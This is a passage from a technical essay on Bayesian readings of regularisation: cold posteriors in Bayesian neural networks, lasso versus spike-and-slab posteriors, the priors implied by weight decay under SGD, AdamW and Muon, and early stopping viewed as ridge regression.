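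The outputs of a neural network are highly nonlinear in its weights, so the function at the peak may differ from those of typical posterior draws. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) argue in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that in large networks the prior tends to determine the scale of the posterior. Typical draws then have much larger weights than the peak.

### What a point estimate leaves out

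As in the framework of Bissiri and colleagues, the posterior minimises the expected loss plus a divergence from the prior. Writing it this way shows exactly which part of the problem a point estimate drops. For any distribution q over the parameters, define

F(q) = average over q of −log p(D|θ) + KL(q ‖ prior)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

F(q) = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log p(D)

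The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the posterior minimises F. The minimum is minus the log evidence. Many approximate methods for neural networks minimise F over a restricted family of distributions. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) describes the common mean-field version, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian.

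Expanding the divergence splits F differently:

F(q) = average over q of [−log p(D|θ) − log p(θ)] − entropy of q

The expression in brackets is the penalised loss. Entropy measures how spread out q is. Without the entropy term, the best q puts all its mass at the minimum of the penalised loss, which is the MAP estimate.

In the running example, let q be a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Up to a constant,

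F = 2(1.5 − m)² + m² + 3s² − log s

The terms in m are the penalised loss, and minimising them gives m = 1.0. Minimising the terms in s gives s² = 1/6, the posterior variance. Without the entropy term, −log s, the best s would be zero. The two parts separate here because the loss is quadratic. In other models they interact, and the entropy term can shift q towards a broad region that doesn't contain the lowest point of the penalised loss.

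The split also explains why the MAP estimate depends on the coordinates. Changing coordinates adds a Jacobian term to the average log-prior and subtracts the same term from the entropy. The two changes cancel in F, so F is the same in all coordinates. The penalised loss omits the entropy, so its Jacobian term does not cancel.

We can also keep only part of the entropy by multiplying it by a number T, the temperature. The minimiser is then proportional to

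[p(D|θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this distribution is the posterior. As T falls, it narrows, and as T approaches zero it concentrates at the MAP estimate. In the running example, it is a Gaussian with mean 1.0 and variance T/6. Researchers call it a cold posterior when T is below 1.

### Sampling the posterior of a neural network

If the prior and the likelihood are right, T = 1 should give the best predictions. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled from the posteriors of standard networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo and averaged the predictions. At T = 1, these averages were systematically worse than predictions from single networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method. Lowering the temperature far below 1 improved them significantly, for example in a 20-layer residual network that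 classified CIFAR-10 images. Wenzel and colleagues questioned the value of approximating the posterior more accurately if the true posterior predicts poorly.

Izmailov and colleagues responded by using a sampler that needs far more computation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current weights as the position of a particle, simulates its motion over the surface of the log posterior, and takes the end of the path as the next sample. Each step needs the gradient over the whole data set. On CIFAR-10 they used a similar network, 40,960 training images and a Gaussian prior of variance 1/5. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks to average. Each sample took about 70,000 steps. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data, and they spread it over as many as 512 specialised processors.

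At T = 1, the average beat a single SGD-trained network in accuracy and log score on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB film reviews. It also beat a 50-member deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different starting points. On the film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues had also reported a benefit from cooling, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log score of the temperatures tested.

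The sampled average did badly, however, when Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images in 16 ways, such as by adding noise. It was the least robust of the methods they compared, and under heavy corruption even a single SGD-trained network did better. Lowering the temperature made the average considerably more robust. Averaging is optimal when new data follow the same model as the training data, which corrupted images do not.

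The sampler was not exact either. A standard check compares the variation between chains with the variation within each one. On CIFAR-10, the chains agreed closely for 91% of the predicted probabilities, but some weights differed widely between chains. The evidence is therefore strong for predictions on ordinary test images, but weaker for claims about the posterior over the weights.

### Explanations for cold posteriors

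Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image. Using the code of Wenzel and colleagues, they found that the effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. Augmentation in effect gives the network more data than the likelihood counts, so a narrower posterior may be reasonable. But Cheng and colleagues cite work by Nabarro and others in which the effect persisted even when the model accounted for augmentation in a principled way.

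Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, propose that common priors greatly overestimate the noise in the labels. The labels in benchmarks such as CIFAR have been checked carefully, so a second labelling would reveal little. A model that assumes noisy labels therefore learns too little from each one. For a regression model with Gaussian noise, cooling is exactly equivalent to changing the noise variance and the prior variance. In the running example, a temperature of 0.5 gives the ordinary posterior for noise variance 0.5 and prior variance 0.25. Tuning the temperature is like choosing a prior variance from the data. For classifiers, Adlam and colleagues find no exact equivalence but argue that cooling often represents real beliefs about the labels better.

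The approximation can also be at fault. Suppose an instrument measures only the sum of two quantities, four times, with the usual noise and priors. In the exact posterior, each quantity has variance 0.30, but the two are negatively correlated, so their sum has variance 0.20. The mean-field approximation cannot represent the correlation, so it makes the variance of each quantity too small, at 0.17, and the variance of their sum too large, at 0.33. A temperature of 0.6 corrects the variance of the sum but shrinks the variance of each quantity even further. Cheng and colleagues summarise 2026 results by Odgers and others, who found the same pattern in mean-field approximations and showed that cooling partly compensates for it.

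To test how much the prior and the approximation each contribute, Cheng and colleagues trained networks on three image data sets without augmentation, using seven approximate methods, four shapes of prior (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The method mattered much more than the shape of the prior, which made almost no difference. Mean-field methods improved markedly with cooling but were the weakest even at their best temperatures.

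The best results came from particle methods, which train several networks together and push them apart so that they do not all reach the same solution. These methods often matched or beat SGD, and their results depended little on temperature. At very low temperatures the push is negligible compared with the pull towards high posterior density, so the particles are essentially an ensemble of separate peaks. Such ensembles did as well as particles at T = 1, or slightly better, which suggests that most of the gain came from averaging several different solutions and little from the spread around each one. The experiments were limited because Cheng and colleagues fixed the widths of the priors, ran only three random seeds per setting and chose training settings by accuracy, which may not favour settings that give good probabilities.

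A deep ensemble's log score cannot be worse than the average log score of its members. This is because the logarithm is concave, so the log of an average probability is at least the average of the logs. The ensemble's score can still be worse than the best member's, so an ensemble is not guaranteed to beat one carefully chosen network.

The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which an agent uses the uncertainty in a neural network to decide which actions to try. It compared five temperatures on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 50 random seeds each, and scores were clearly higher at lower temperatures. This may seem surprising, because cooling understates the uncertainty that the agent relies on to explore. The paper treats the effect as a sign that the assumed model is wrong.

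### The lasso's posterior

Both a theorem and experiments support using the posterior's peak in sparse problems. *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors* (Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart, 2015) studies n unknown numbers, most of them zero, each measured once with noise variance 1. If s of the numbers are nonzero, the lasso with Donoho and Johnstone's threshold, λ = √(2 log n), has a total squared error of order s log n, which is close to the best possible in the worst case.

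The matching Laplace prior has density proportional to exp(−λ|θ|). Castillo and colleagues study the whole posterior under this prior when all the true values are zero. They prove that, for any λ that grows more slowly than √n and some constant δ, the posterior probability of vectors shorter than δ√n × min(1/λ, 1) goes to zero as n grows. With the usual λ, the posterior therefore puts almost all its mass at a squared distance of at least order n/log n from the truth, whereas the best achievable error is of order log n.

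With n = 10,000, the usual λ is 4.29. If every true value is zero, the lasso returns zero for all of them in about 84% of data sets, and its average total squared error is about 0.02. This error is about 100 for the posterior mean and about 1,000 for a typical draw from the posterior.

A single reading with noise variance 1 gives little information about a number whose prior standard deviation is only 0.33, so the posterior for each number stays about as wide as the prior, and the 10,000 small errors add up. The mode avoids this because it is exactly zero unless the reading exceeds 4.29 in size.

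A larger λ would narrow the posterior but also shrink the real effects. Van der Pas, Salomond and Schmidt-Hieber (2015), in *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem*, calculate that λ must be at least of order √(n/log n) for the lower bound to stop being a problem. For n = 10,000 that is about 33, and the prior would shrink an effect of 20 noise standard deviations almost to zero.

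Castillo and colleagues conclude that the full posterior is "a useless object" for measuring uncertainty. They attribute the lasso's success to the geometry of the mode, not to its Bayesian interpretation. Their theorem covers only direct readings, but *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Shrinkage for High Dimensional Regression* (Song and Liang, 2017) addresses regression with many predictors. It reports that, under regularity conditions, the posterior under the Laplace prior fails to converge to the true coefficients when error is measured by the sum of absolute differences.

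### Blaming the prior

A defender of the full posterior can reply that the Laplace prior was wrong and the posterior was computed correctly from it. With λ = 4.29, the squares of 10,000 draws from this prior add up to about 1,090, give or take 50, so a vector of zeros is practically impossible under it. In decision theory, the posterior mean has the lowest average squared error over vectors drawn from the prior, and its error on them is about 10% lower than the lasso's. The theorem instead concerns the posterior when the true vector is very improbable under the prior.

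The remedy is a prior that gives positive probability to exact zeros, such as the spike-and-slab prior. Suppose each of the 10,000 numbers is nonzero with probability 1/10,000, and the nonzero ones come from a slab, here a Laplace distribution of scale 1. If all the true values are zero, the average squared length of a posterior draw is at most about 2, compared with 1,000 under the Laplace prior alone. The spike-and-slab prior also shrinks large effects less. For a reading of 10, its posterior mean is 9.0, while the lasso estimate is 5.7.

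Castillo and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates around the true coefficients at a near-optimal rate if the prior probability of a model falls slightly faster than exponentially with its number of nonzero coefficients. For regression they also assume, as lasso theory does, that the predictors are not too strongly correlated. The slab can be wide because it no longer has to produce the zeros. If it is wide enough, the spread of the posterior is also a valid measure of uncertainty, which the lasso does not provide on its own.

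Van der Pas and colleagues give conditions under which continuous priors, which put no probability mass exactly at zero, reach the optimal rate. Such a prior needs a large amount of mass very close to zero and tails at least as heavy as a Laplace distribution's, though not too heavy. Several priors qualify, including the horseshoe. Its MAP estimate is always zero and therefore useless, but its posterior is close to optimal, which is the reverse of the Laplace prior. Song and Liang extend the result to regression with more predictors than observations. In their simulations, Bayesian methods with suitable priors selected variables more accurately than the lasso and SCAD.

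The same conflict affects predictions. Ročková proves that the predictive average under a Laplace prior cannot reach the best rate in sparse problems, because the true zeros call for a large λ and the real effects for a small one. Spike-and-slab priors do reach it, including a version that learns the proportion of nonzero values from the data. Ročková also finds that the best prior settings for prediction differ from the best settings for estimation.

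Polson and Scott point out that penalties shrinking large effects less than the lasso does often produce posteriors with several peaks, and the highest peak may be a misleading summary of the others. They also cite examples by Hans in which the lasso sets a coefficient to zero even though the full posterior leaves its size very uncertain.

### The cost of computing the posterior

The lasso is a convex problem, and standard algorithms solve it for very large numbers of predictors. With p predictors, a spike-and-slab prior spreads its probability over 2ᵖ sets of nonzero coefficients. In 2015, Castillo and colleagues reported that some methods for computing such posteriors could handle hundreds or thousands of predictors, far fewer than the lasso could. They expected the limit to rise. The same year, van der Pas and colleagues noted that the computation was less complex than researchers had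 believed.

Continuous priors make sampling easier. Song and Liang explain that a sampler for a spike-and-slab prior must jump between models of different sizes, which they call the major obstacle to Bayesian methods in this field. With a continuous prior there is only one model, and gradient-based samplers such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can explore its posterior. But coefficients drawn from a continuous posterior are never exactly zero, so the analyst must set a threshold to decide which ones count as nonzero.

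For neural networks, the extra computation continues after training. Averaging over the 720 networks that Izmailov and colleagues sampled requires 720 evaluations for every prediction, and they state that they do not propose their sampler as a practical method. Approximations that need less computation may lose the advantage altogether, as the mean-field results of Cheng and colleagues show. The answer is also harder to check. In a convex problem, a short gradient calculation can confirm that a point is the minimum, but no comparable test can prove that a sampler has covered the whole posterior.

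## Weight decay in neural networks

Most people who train a neural network keep a single set of weights, and many use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. The usual justification is a zero-mean Gaussian prior on the weights. Whether the trained network is a MAP estimate under that prior depends on the training algorithm and the network's architecture.

### Shrinking and penalising under gradient descent

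Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance against the gradient of the loss. A penalty of ½λΣθ² adds λθ to the gradient, so a step with learning rate η is

θ ← θ − η(gradient + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η × gradient

The right-hand side is weight decay, which shrinks each weight by the fraction ηλ and then takes the ordinary step. In the running example, the negative log-likelihood 2(1.5 − θ)² has gradient 4(θ − 1.5), and a prior variance of 0.5 gives λ = 2. With η = 0.1, each step first shrinks θ by 20%. Starting from 0, θ moves to 0.60, 0.84 and 0.94, approaching the MAP estimate of 1.0. The two forms also match at every step when training uses random mini-batches.

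Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, point out that people often overlook the role of the learning rate. The original 1988 form of weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction r per step, which corresponds to λ = r/η. If r stays at 0.2 and η falls from 0.1 to 0.05, λ doubles to 4, the implied prior variance halves to 0.25, and the estimate drops to 0.75. Training schedules often lower the learning rate several times, and each cut would narrow the prior if r stayed fixed. Loshchilov and Hutter avoid this by multiplying the learning rate and the decay by the same schedule factor.

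Momentum, which adds up past gradients, changes the conversion again. If each step keeps 90% of the accumulated gradient and the decay acts directly on the weights, the gradients build up to ten times their size but the decay does not. Training still settles at a ridge estimate, but λ is one tenth of r/η.

### Adam and AdamW

Adam, a popular optimiser, gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of g², and moves the weight by −ηm/√v. A weight decay can enter this update in two places. Leaving out some small corrections, the versions are:

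| Version | Gradient g that Adam averages | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with an L2 penalty | gradient of the loss + λθ | θ ← θ − ηm/√v |
| AdamW (decoupled decay) | gradient of the loss | θ ← θ − ηm/√v − ηλθ |

With the L2 penalty, Adam divides the shrinkage by √v, so weights with large typical gradients shrink least. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and have typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. The penalty shrinks the first by about 0.000001 per step and the second by about 0.0001. AdamW shrinks both by 0.00001. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no single L2 coefficient can reproduce decoupled decay when the optimiser scales different weights' gradients by different amounts.

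The L2 version is nevertheless closer to MAP estimation. If Adam with the penalty converges, it stops where the loss gradient plus λθ is zero, whatever v is, and that is a stationary point of the penalised loss. The uneven scaling affects only how fast each weight gets there, although training usually ends before the slow weights arrive.

AdamW has a weaker connection to the prior than Adam with an L2 penalty, but it works better in practice. Loshchilov and Hutter report a 15% relative improvement in test error on small-image classification. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that decoupled weight decay was consistently more accurate than an L2 penalty wherever the two differ.

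If Adam's divisor were a fixed number sⱼ for each weight, AdamW would still minimise a penalised loss. The weights would settle where the gradient plus λsⱼθⱼ is zero, so the penalty is ½λΣsⱼθⱼ². (Loshchilov and Hutter's formula has an extra division by the learning rate.) The matching prior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(λsⱼ), which is narrower for weights with larger past gradients. This prior is strange because those gradients depend on the data and the optimiser's path.

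Zhang and colleagues extend this to optimisers that multiply the gradient by the inverse of a matrix C. Decoupled decay then approximately penalises θᵀCθ. In linear regression, if C is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, this penalty is the average squared prediction, so the decay penalises large outputs instead of large weights. Their largest gains came from an optimiser of this kind. On CIFAR-10 images, without normalisation layers or data augmentation, decay raised its accuracy from 83.9% to 89.8%, and that of SGD from 83.2% to 84.9%.

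### A bound on each weight

In Adam the divisor is not fixed, and the resting point of AdamW can look quite different. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove a theorem about where the algorithm ends up. It has these conditions:

- Every step uses the gradient over the full data set.
- The loss is continuously differentiable.
- The averaging constant for the gradient, β₁, is no larger than the one for its square, β₂, and β₂ is below 1. The usual values are 0.9 and 0.999.
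- The learning rate never increases, and the sum of all learning rates is infinite.
- The weights converge to some point.

That point is then a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the unpenalised loss, subject to every weight lying between −1/λ and 1/λ. This means that the gradient is zero for each weight inside the bounds, and that for a weight at a bound, the loss could fall only if the weight moved further out. If the loss is convex, the limit is the constrained minimum. The theorem does not guarantee that the weights converge. Xie and Li also give a counterexample for β₁ greater than β₂.

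The reason is that near convergence the gradient hardly changes, so m approaches the gradient, √v approaches its absolute value, and their ratio approaches +1 or −1. The update becomes

θ ← θ − η × sign(gradient) − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλ × (±1/λ)

Each step is a weighted average of the current weight and one of the two bounds. A weight with a persistent nonzero gradient therefore drifts to its bound and cannot cross it.

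In the running example, λ = 1 puts the bound at 1.0, and AdamW ends there because the data loss is smallest at θ = 1.5, above the bound. With λ = 0.5 the bound is 2, so θ settles at 1.5, where the gradient changes sign, as it would without decay. Ridge regression, by contrast, shrinks the estimate at every positive λ.

| λ | Ridge estimate, penalty ½λθ² | AdamW's bound, 1/λ | AdamW's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
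| 0.1 | 1.46 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the loss by a positive constant does not change AdamW's path, because the constant cancels in m/√v. Summed and averaged losses therefore give the same path, although switching between them changes the ridge prior by a factor of n. With 400 readings averaging 1.5 and λ = 1, AdamW's limit is still 1.0.

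If the loss is a convex negative log-likelihood, the constrained minimum is also the MAP estimate under a uniform prior on the box where each weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ. This is an inference from Xie and Li's result, which they describe as constrained optimisation without making any claim about priors.

### Noisy gradients

The box is often very large. In *FAdam*, Hwang (2024) trains an image model with AdamW at λ = 0.0001, which gives a bound of 10,000. Typical network weights are a few hundredths in size, so they would never reach this bound, and the theorem alone would suggest that the decay has no effect.

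In practice, training uses mini-batches, whose gradient noise inflates v. Suppose that in the running example the gradient noise has standard deviation 4, the learning rate is small and λ = 0.5. The ratio m/√v is then about gradient/√(gradient² + 16), well below 1 in size. Setting the average update to zero gives an estimate of 0.96, compared with 1.5 in the full-batch limit. When the noise is much larger than the gradient, the divisor is nearly constant, and AdamW acts approximately like ridge regression with a penalty of λ times the noise's standard deviation.

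The implied prior then depends on the batch size. A batch 16 times as large cuts the noise to 1 and moves the estimate to 1.29, even though the statistician's beliefs have not changed. So neither the Gaussian nor the box describes the prior implied by mini-batch AdamW.

### Other update rules and their constraints

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It replaces the accumulated gradient matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, so the update has the same size in every direction. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) reports that Muon was used to train the language models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4.

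*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that Muon with decoupled weight decay λ converges to a KKT point of the loss, subject to each weight matrix having spectral norm at most 1/λ. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. The paper also covers noisy gradients, but its bound on the distance from a KKT point then includes a term that shrinks only with larger batches.

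Their result comes from a general formula. Take an optimiser whose update is the gradient of a convex function K, evaluated at the accumulated negative gradient. With decoupled decay, it minimises

loss(θ) + (1/λ) K*(λθ)

where K*(x) is the largest value of x·y − K(y) over all y. If K is half the sum of squares, the update is ordinary gradient descent and K* is also half the sum of squares, so the penalty is ½λΣθ². If K is a norm, K* is zero inside a region and infinite outside it.

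| Update | K | Implied penalty | Matching prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Half the sum of squares | ½λΣθ² | Gaussian, variance 1/λ |
| Sign of the gradient | Sum of absolute values | Each weight at most 1/λ in size | Uniform on a box |
| Muon | Sum of singular values | Spectral norm at most 1/λ | Uniform on matrices within the bound |

The last column is again an inference and assumes that the loss is a summed negative log-likelihood. The same line of code, θ ← θ − ηλθ, corresponds to three different priors, depending on the rest of the update.

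The two bounds differ greatly for large matrices. With λ = 0.1, the box allows each weight to reach 10, but a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix in which every weight is 0.01 already has a spectral norm of 10, which is Muon's bound. If the weights are instead independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, the spectral norm is only about 0.6. Muon's constraint therefore limits the combined effect of the weights. For a single weight, as in the running example, the two bounds are identical.

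### Decoupled decay as Bayesian filtering

Aitchison (2018), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, derives decoupled decay from a different Bayesian model. The unknown is the best value of one weight given the current values of all the others. The other weights change during training, so this best value drifts. Aitchison models the drift at each step as a slight pull towards zero plus random noise:

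w*(t+1) = (1 − η²/2σ²) w*(t) + noise of variance η²

On its own, this process has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance of about σ². Each mini-batch gradient is a noisy measurement of the gap between w* and the current estimate.

A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity, alternates between prediction and correction. The prediction step shrinks the estimate by multiplying it by (1 − η²/2σ²). The correction step adds the mini-batch gradient of the log-likelihood, multiplied by the filter's current variance. The variance scales the gradient but not the shrinkage, so the weight decay is decoupled. With plenty of data, the variance approaches η/√v and the filter becomes AdamW, while with little data the variance stays near σ² and the filter resembles SGD.

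Ordinary Bayes' rule uses the Gaussian prior once, for a fixed parameter. In this account, the prior acts at every step, as the filter pulls a moving target towards zero and gradually forgets old data. If the model has only one weight, no other weights can move, so the drift and the decay are both zero. The filter then reduces to ordinary Bayes' rule and gives 1.0 for the running example.

Aitchison suggests η = 0.001 and σ² = 0.001, which give a shrinkage of 0.0005 per step. The final algorithm, however, replaces this derived value with a freely chosen λ. The theory explains why the gradient scaling is not applied to the decay, but we can no longer infer the width of the prior from a tuned λ.

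### Disagreement about AdamW

Researchers still disagree about whether AdamW approximates MAP estimation. Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, describe AdamW as the closest gradient-based analogue of MAP inference with a Gaussian prior. They equate a weight decay of λ with a prior variance of 1/λ, although their loss is an average over N examples. Even for an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent, the correct variance would be 1/(Nλ), 200 times smaller in their experiment. They include the factor of N elsewhere in the paper, when they use Adam to find a MAP estimate.

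Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues instead that decoupled decay breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation. Musat's view is better supported mathematically, because AdamW's resting point is the Gaussian MAP estimate only in special cases, such as when Adam's divisor is the same constant for every weight.

Hwang argues that the running average v should estimate the Fisher information, which comes from the log-likelihood, and that a penalty inside the loss distorts this estimate. Hwang accepts that weight decay can be a prior, but suggests that the usual L2 term may not represent the model's true prior. Hwang's optimiser keeps the decay out of v but still divides it by √v. Without clipping, it comes to rest where the gradient plus λθ is zero, which is again a stationary point of the Gaussian-penalised loss.

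Hwang's design also shrinks weights with large gradients least, which is what Loshchilov and Hutter blame for Adam's poor results. Their explanations for AdamW's success therefore conflict. Hwang's optimiser beat Adam and its variants on language, speech and image models, but it differs from them in several ways, so those comparisons do not show which explanation is right.

### Networks that ignore the scale of their weights

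Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the input to each unit to have a standard mean and variance. Batch normalisation computes these statistics over a batch of examples, and layer normalisation computes them over the units of a layer. Multiplying all of a normalised layer's weights by a positive constant leaves its output unchanged. For example, the weight vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) give the same output.

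Under a Gaussian prior of variance 0.5, the penalties for these two vectors are 25 and 0.25. Shrinking the vector by another factor of ten leaves the fit unchanged and reduces the penalty again, so the penalised loss keeps falling as the weights approach zero. The weights cannot equal zero, because the normalisation would then divide by zero. The penalised loss therefore has no minimum, and the MAP estimate does not exist.

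The full posterior does exist, since the prior is proper and the likelihood is bounded. A Gaussian prior with equal variances gives every direction the same probability, whatever its width, and the likelihood depends only on the direction. The width therefore affects neither the posterior over functions nor the evidence, so evidence maximisation cannot determine it.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, shows that the decay instead controls the speed of learning. When the weights shrink by a factor of ten, the function stays the same but its gradient becomes ten times as large. A gradient step of the same learning rate then turns the weight vector 100 times as far. The effective learning rate is η divided by the squared length of the weights for SGD, and η divided by the length for Adam.

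Rescaling the weights does not change the function, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector. Without decay, every step therefore makes the vector longer, and the effective learning rate falls towards zero. With decay, the growth and the shrinkage eventually balance. For SGD, the length settles in proportion to the fourth root of η/λ, which makes the effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ). (van Laarhoven gives √(η/λ), but this does not follow from the length and contradicts the paper's finding that the best η is proportional to 1/λ.) In the long run, doubling the weight decay has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

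van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network. The best learning rate fell in proportion to 1/λ for SGD and 1/√λ for Adam, as the theory predicts. When the training code reset each weight vector to length one after every step, the effect of λ almost disappeared, except at very large values.

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. With SGD on CIFAR-100, weight decay raised the accuracy of a 32-layer residual network from 73.6% to 77.7%. All its layers except the last had batch normalisation. Applying decay only to the last layer, where a penalty could constrain the function, made little difference, while applying it only to the normalised layers gave most of the gain. They then trained a network without decay and, after each pass through the data, rescaled its weights to the lengths recorded in a run with decay. This rescaling does not change the network's predictions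 at that moment, but it closed almost all of the accuracy gap. Adding decay to the last layer closed the rest.

These experiments used image classifiers trained on the same examples many times. Language models also use weight decay, normally in its decoupled form. Musat cites *Pretraining under infinite compute* (2026), by Kim and others, for the claim that keeping weights small remains essential as computing power grows.

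### Small weights and short programs

Musat connects the size of the weights to a different prior, one over computer programs. The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly and has unlimited working memory, so it can run any program. It has no normalisation layers, and its weights have constant precision, meaning each is a multiple of a fixed number δ within a fixed range.

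The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat proves that, as K(f) grows, the smallest possible sum of |θ|ᵖ over the weights of a network that computes f approaches

δᵖ × K(f) / log₂ K(f)

in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to one. This holds for any p of at least 1, including the squared penalty. A nonzero weight costs at least δᵖ, and its value can store only a fixed number of bits. Its position among the other weights stores more, roughly the logarithm of the number of nonzero weights. A program of one million bits therefore needs about 50,000 nonzero weights, if we apply the limiting formula directly.

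The universal prior gives each function f a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(f). MAP estimation under this prior minimises the length of a two-part message, which is K(f) bits for the function plus the negative log-likelihood in bits. Musat proves that, for the function with the lowest norm-penalised loss, the ratio of this length to the shortest possible length tends to one as the task becomes more complex.

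This is weaker than finding the MAP estimate. If the shortest message is a million bits and the penalised solution takes 1% more, its posterior probability is lower by a factor of 2 to the power 10,000. The theorem also requires λ to grow with the logarithm of the shortest message length, which depends on the data and which nobody can compute in general. A prior fixed in advance would not depend on the data.

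Musat's partial results on full weight priors are negative. If a network's weights are drawn independently from one distribution and the network grows without limit, the expected number of nonzero weights either becomes infinite, and networks with a small norm have vanishing probability, or stays finite, and almost every network never produces any output. Using the smallest norm directly as the negative log-prior over functions also fails. The number of functions grows roughly as 2^K, while this prior falls only exponentially in K/log₂ K, so its total mass is infinite.

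The theorem describes global minima of a norm-penalised loss, and Musat does not study whether training finds them. AdamW does not minimise that loss in general. Its full-batch limit bounds each weight separately but not the number of nonzero weights, so the link to program length does not carry over.

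## Early stopping, dropout and other regularisers without a penalty term

Weight decay resembles a penalty, but other common regularisers add nothing to the loss and instead change how long training runs or corrupt the input data. We can derive a prior that would make the result a MAP estimate for some of these methods, but no such prior exists for others.

### Stopping gradient descent early

Gradient descent that starts from zero gradually approaches the least-squares solution. Early stopping halts it before it gets there, usually when the error on held-out data begins to rise.

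Take a linear model with the loss ½Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))². Let X be the matrix of inputs, with one row per observation, and let S = XᵀX. After we rotate the coefficients so that the directions are independent, each direction has a curvature s, which is an eigenvalue of S. If the steps are very small, the coefficient θ in that direction moves towards its least-squares value θ̂ at the rate s(θ̂ − θ). Starting from zero, it reaches

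θ(t) = (1 − exp(−ts)) θ̂

at time t. A penalty of ½qθ² would give sθ̂/(s + q) instead, and the two estimates are equal if

q = s / (exp(ts) − 1)

In matrix form the penalty is ½θᵀQθ, with Q = S(exp(tS) − I)⁻¹. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani derive this result in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018). Their loss is averaged over the n observations, which divides S by n, so reaching the same estimate takes n times as long. They point out that, with Gaussian noise, the stopped estimate is exactly the posterior mean, and so also the MAP estimate, under a Gaussian prior with covariance σ²Q⁻¹. The prior is proper at every finite t, even in directions the data do not measure, where q equals 1/t.

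In the running example, s is 4 and the least-squares value is 1.5. Training reaches 1.0 at t = 0.275, where q = 2 and the implied prior variance is 0.5, the same as the original prior's variance.

With several directions, the prior variance depends on how well the data measure each one. At t = 0.275 it is 0.5 in a direction with s = 4, 0.32 in one with s = 1, and 0.275 in one that the data do not measure at all. This implies an odd belief that effects tend to be larger in the directions the experiment happens to measure well. The prior also changes with the sample size. With 40 readings and the same t, its variance is about 1,500, so it hardly regularises at all. If the loss is averaged and t is held fixed, the implied prior instead narrows as the sample grows, as it does with a constant λ on an averaged loss.

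If training starts at θ₀ instead of zero, the same calculation gives a prior with mean θ₀.

### Early stopping compared with ridge

For small ts, early stopping and ridge regression with λ = 1/t shrink the least-squares estimate almost equally. They then separate.

| ts | Fraction of θ̂ kept by early stopping | Fraction kept by ridge, λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
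| 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Ali and colleagues use these fractions to bound the error. The fraction of the true coefficient that early stopping leaves out, exp(−ts), is never larger than ridge's, 1/(1 + ts), so its bias is never larger. The fraction it keeps is at most 1.30 times ridge's, so its squared error from noise is at most 1.30², or 1.69, times ridge's. The total squared error in the coefficients is therefore at most 1.69 times ridge's, whatever the true coefficients are. For predictions at new inputs, they prove the same bound only on average over true coefficients drawn from a prior with equal variance in every direction.

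Under that prior, ridge with the best λ is optimal, and the best early-stopped estimate has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 predictors, their lowest errors differed by 0.4%.

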